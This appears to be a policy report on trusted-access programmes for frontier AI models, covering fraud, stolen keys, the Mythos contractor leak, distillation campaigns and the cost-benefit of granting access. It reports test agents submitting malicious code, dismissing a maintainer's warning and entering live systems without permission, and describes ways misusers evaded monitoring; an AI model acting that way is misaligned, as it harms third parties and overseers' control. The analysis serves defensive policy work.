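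Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions have moved closer since April, and they have almost reversed on access for independent researchers. An independent researcher who qualifies for Anthropic's Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards for defensive work. In OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher would normally get GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards, although OpenAI said in November that it was extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more individuals.

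## Which platform failures carry over to AI access

Graduated permission systems on Wikipedia, in open-source projects and in app stores have failed in several ways over many years. People fake the evidence used to grant permissions, misuse a permission, give it to someone else, have it stolen, or hold far more power than their work needs. Removing permissions can also be slow, or a group with its own aims can control the process. AI programmes should expect these failures only where they share the conditions that caused them on the platforms.

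### Evidence an attacker can produce

Wikipedia's 500-edit rule is easy to game because software counts the edits and nobody judges them. The trusted access programmes avoid this by checking identities and, for the higher tiers, professional records. Ordinary AI accounts are more exposed to gaming because one organisation can open thousands of them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

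By September the number of accused developers had risen to seven, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of these figures.

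These accounts show that ordinary identities are easy to obtain, but they don't show that anyone has fooled a trusted access programme. Still, Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its pathways for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

Genuine evidence, such as a credit for finding a software flaw, can also mislead, because it shows that someone can find flaws but not what else they do with them. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. One member of a Chinese espionage group had been an intern at a security company and was applying to another.

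Identity checks have a similar limit. One criminal group built fake verification pages that sent the real service everything a victim entered. The victim completed a genuine check, and the criminals kept the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report anyone using this trick against a trusted access programme.

### Approved users who turn to misuse

Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before misusing maintainer access. An attacker who wants a vetted AI account doesn't need to put in a similar period of work, so the main difficulty is obtaining the credentials.

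Suppose an attacker spends K on a small testing firm with a year-old registration, two certified testers and a client reference. If q is the chance that the firm is approved, p is the chance that someone stops the misuse, and G is the gain if it succeeds, then misuse is profitable on average when q(1−p)G > K. Assuming K is $200,000 and both probabilities are 50%, G must exceed $800,000. If monitoring raised p to 90%, G would have to exceed $4 million. One extortion group in Anthropic's September report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data, so better monitoring could make the attempt unprofitable for such a group.

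There appears to be no documented case of a vetted member misusing or reselling this access. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This evidence is encouraging but weak. OpenAI's programme began only in February 2026, and Jia Tan waited almost 14 months after gaining commit access before misusing it. Misuse can also look much like authorised testing. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

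### The Mythos contractor incident

The best-documented failure so far involved people Anthropic had never approved. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to the partners in Project Glasswing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used this person's access and information from a data breach at another company to find the model.

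Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided offensive work to escape detection and also had access to other unreleased models.

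The group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco) described the investigation as ongoing, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its outcome.

Checking the Glasswing partners more carefully would not have helped, because the group got in through a contractor. David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. His figure is a guess, but approving 40 organisations can give access to many more than 40 people.

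### Stolen keys and sessions

Attackers have also stolen access from ordinary customers. Many programs reach an AI model through an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic describes criminals who stole one and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related groups entirely on stolen keys, hiding the requests among the owners' own.

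Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic began locking people out of their accounts in August 2026 because malware had stolen their login sessions. One criminal group looked for an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have ended the three-week theft within a week, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement key. But in one of the break-ins Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Stronger logins should prevent more of these thefts than shorter-lived keys would.

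Both developers also restrict the sharing of access. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic lets an organisation add only people from the team named in its application. OpenAI's terms for government users forbid reselling access or passing on other people's requests. These rules give the developer grounds to remove someone, but no way to detect that an approved user has lent a colleague a laptop.

### One approval, many targets

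When a Wikimedia employee ran a forgotten script in March 2026, the script acted with all of his permissions. An AI agent likewise acts with whatever access its user has given it, and it can take thousands of steps without anyone checking them. Trusted access programmes approve people or teams rather than particular targets, so one careless instruction can affect a system that nobody meant to test.

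The developers' own tests show that this can happen without a dishonest user. During AISI's test in July, an agent submitted malicious code, and when a maintainer objected, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

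Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six, models entered the live systems of three organisations without permission, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 intrusions, though tests differ from ordinary work. All six took place in an environment operated by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

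The programmes limit this power in some ways. Anthropic tells organisations with several tiers to keep each in a separate workspace, and GPT-6 Cyber's training should help keep it within an agreed scope. However, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue has no filters around some models, so it relies more on vetting, monitoring and the models' own training.

### Removal without a hearing

An AI developer can close an account in seconds, whereas Wikipedia took years to remove some administrators because volunteers had to collect evidence and persuade a committee. Keeping the person out is harder. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days and later used consumer subscriptions under new identities. A banned member of a trusted access programme would have more trouble returning, because a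 new application needs a new verified identity.

The company can use the access process to serve its own interests, even though users can't capture it. Anthropic sells a security product and also decides which security firms may use its strongest models. There is no evidence that it has used this power against a competitor, but a firm that suspected this would have to complain to Anthropic itself.

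Wrongful removal is already a problem with AI access. OpenAI told customers in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that a technical fault had ended Daybreak Blue access for some verified users, who then had to verify themselves again. One user reported that the second verification failed. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user with trusted access reported losing the whole account despite working the same way as before.

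A recruiter described a third case in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. OpenAI had closed the recruiter's account for "Cyber Abuse", apparently because the recruiter had pasted in CVs from candidates for security jobs, and rejected the appeal in what looked like a form letter. These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not share, which outsiders can't check without an independent appeal.

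### Can anyone undo the damage?

Any editor can revert a bad change to Wikipedia, but nobody can recall an exploit or a laboratory protocol once a model has delivered it. Some of the harm can still be prevented. Computer owners can block an exploit by installing a fix. There is no equivalent fix for a protocol that makes a virus spread more easily, but the person who receives it still needs a laboratory, materials and time, and someone may notice before they finish.

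Platforms can also cause irreversible damage, as the document reader on Google Play and the xz releases showed. Access to hazardous AI capabilities is therefore more like permission to publish software than permission to edit an article.

The developer is supposed to have the advantage of monitoring every request and being able to cut off access immediately, and sometimes this works. Anthropic detected one copying campaign while it was still running, before the company responsible had released the model it was training. In May 2026, an automatic filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

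But the developer doesn't keep or examine everything. The covert platform behind the chikungunya requests used a service that stored no data, so the developer couldn't see what the requests contained. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automatic safety flags, so Anthropic offers its programme there only to organisations that are exempt from data retention.

Dangerous users can also look ordinary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of attack techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The common trait among the riskiest users was asking for help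 inside networks they had already entered. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, so those it missed may look even more ordinary.

A user can also spread a project across several companies. The covert research platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither developer saw all the work. Other users avoid notice by keeping their activity ordinary, as the Mythos group did. Monitoring is probably best at catching mass copying, which leaves a pattern across thousands of accounts, and worst at catching one expert who uses a single account sparingly.

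### When access is worth granting

A calculation shows how these weaknesses affect the decision to grant access. Suppose a developer admits N users, of whom a share a are attackers. Each honest user produces a benefit B, which includes safer software for other people. Each attacker has a probability p of being stopped and otherwise causes harm H.

The expected benefit is N(1−a)B and the expected harm is Na(1−p)H. Dividing both by N shows that access is worth granting when

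(1−a)B > a(1−p)H

In the earlier Bayes example, 1.8% of promoted users were attackers. If each honest user's access is worth $10,000 and the developer stops 90% of misuse, access does more good than harm only if the average damage per successful attacker (H) is below about $5.5 million. The table shows how this limit changes. All the inputs are assumptions, because nobody has published measurements of them.

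| Chance of stopping misuse | Break-even harm if 1.8% are attackers | Break-even harm if 0.2% are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.1 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $5.5 million | $50 million |
| 99% | $55 million | $500 million |
| 99.9% | $546 million | $5 billion |

The formula also gives the share of misuse that monitoring has to stop. If 1.8% of admitted users are attackers, a developer that expects $1 million of harm from each successful attacker needs to stop about 45% of misuse. At $100 million it needs to stop 99.5%, and at $1 billion about 99.95%. No developer has shown that it can do this. Where a single success could do that much harm, as with a dangerous virus, a developer has to admit far fewer attackers or withhold the capability.

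An average can hide rare attacks that cause most of the damage. If one successful attacker in 100 causes $1 billion of damage and the other 99 cause none, the average per successful attacker is $10 million, which is above the limit of $5.5 million. Skilled attackers are also likely to do more damage and be harder to catch, so a developer that stops 90% of attackers may prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

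The people who gain from access are not always the ones harmed when it goes wrong. A developer that considered only its own revenue would admit too many users, while one that worried only about blame would admit too few, because the news rarely covers a hospital that was refused access and so never found a flaw in its systems.

### Possible changes, and their costs

Developers could look for **evidence that is harder to fake**, by contacting former clients directly or by requiring several years of responsibly reported flaws instead of a recent one. This would make a shell company harder to build, but it would also shut out honest newcomers, and a spy agency can wait. In the formula, these checks help only if they reduce the attackers' share by enough to make up for the honest users lost.

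**Access for one task.** Providers could require users to prove that they control a system before a model helps to attack it. Anthropic already asks customers who link a cloud account to run a command showing that they administer it, and a similar test could cover the systems users want to attack. This would address OpenAI's difficulty in knowing whether a user is authorised to attack a website. It would not work for malware, which analysts don't own, or for open-source code, since anyone can download a private copy and look for flaws in it.

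**Approvals that expire.** Anthropic makes keys expire, but its published rules don't say when an approved organisation must qualify again. A check every six months could catch people who had changed jobs and accounts nobody used, which were the problem at RubyGems. It wouldn't stop a patient attacker, who would renew. If renewal failed, as OpenAI's faulty reverification did, a security team might lose its tools during an attack. A grace period would help, but it would leave some stale access open for longer.

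**Controls on vendors and agents.** The Mythos group and the six runaway test runs both involved companies that evaluate models. Developers could require evaluators to meet the same login and device rules as customers. They could also give each agent its own account with a fixed list of systems it may contact. But evaluators need some freedom to be useful. A test without internet access may miss what an agent would do with it, and an evaluator is less independent if the developer watches its every action.

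**Appeals outside the company.** An independent reviewer could examine the evidence within a few days of a removal, while the account stays closed. The EU already gives app developers access to an outside body, as described earlier. AI developers might object that explaining a decision teaches attackers how to avoid detection. A reviewer bound to secrecy could see the evidence without sharing it with the user, but the user would then have to trust a partly private hearing.

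### Small teams and people outside the United States

Stricter evidence requirements are hardest to meet for applicants with few credentials, such as independent researchers and new testing firms. Large companies can often meet them with documents they already have.

The grant formula shows when it makes sense to exclude small teams. Suppose 3% of approved small-team applicants are attackers, compared with 1.8% of all approved applicants. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even harm for small teams is about $3.2 million instead of $5.5 million. But if many small teams maintain software that thousands of companies use, access might be worth $20,000 per applicant instead of $10,000. The break-even harm would then be about $6.5 million, making small teams better candidates than the average applicant despite the higher risk.

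A European company that wanted Specialized Access to test its power grid would have to let the US government help judge its security work. The US government may know more than Anthropic about some threats, but it may also favour US companies and allies.

Anthropic doesn't serve some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few had possible military or other harmful uses. The ban therefore stops much more harmless than dangerous work, although the dangerous projects may matter more. It also leads some excluded users to unofficial resellers, which may record their conversations or steal their passwords. These resellers also make it harder for Anthropic to see who is using its models.

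### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download open-weight models, which limits what developers can achieve by restricting access to closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On that estimate, a developer that refuses an attacker today delays the attacker's access to a similar capability by about half a year.

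The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work. After six months, an eighth of the flaws are left if defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months, but about 71% are left if fixing half takes a year. Glasswing's results suggest that finding more flaws may help less than paying people to repair them.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for admitting more users only if attackers lose less than honest users do by using them instead of the restricted model. Under the formula, if attackers could do 60% of the damage with a downloaded model anyway, refusing them prevents only the other 40%, and the break-even harm rises from $5.5 million to about $13.6 million. But honest users can download the same model. If it gives them 60% of the benefit, the two effects cancel out and the break-even harm is $5.5 million again.

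There is some evidence that restrictions push people towards weaker tools. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models also left a bird flu researcher with two of its weakest, which gave mostly clerical help. But the Zhipu case also shows that one developer's safeguards can send an attacker to another developer, so how much those safeguards achieve depends partly on the least careful company.

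Copying could also shorten the delay. If a developer trains an open-weight model on millions of answers from the public models of a company that restricts access, some of the ability becomes available to everyone without the original safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this can pass on dangerous skills even when few of the answers concern biology or hacking. A trusted access programme can't prevent this, because the copying that Anthropic has reported went through ordinary accounts.
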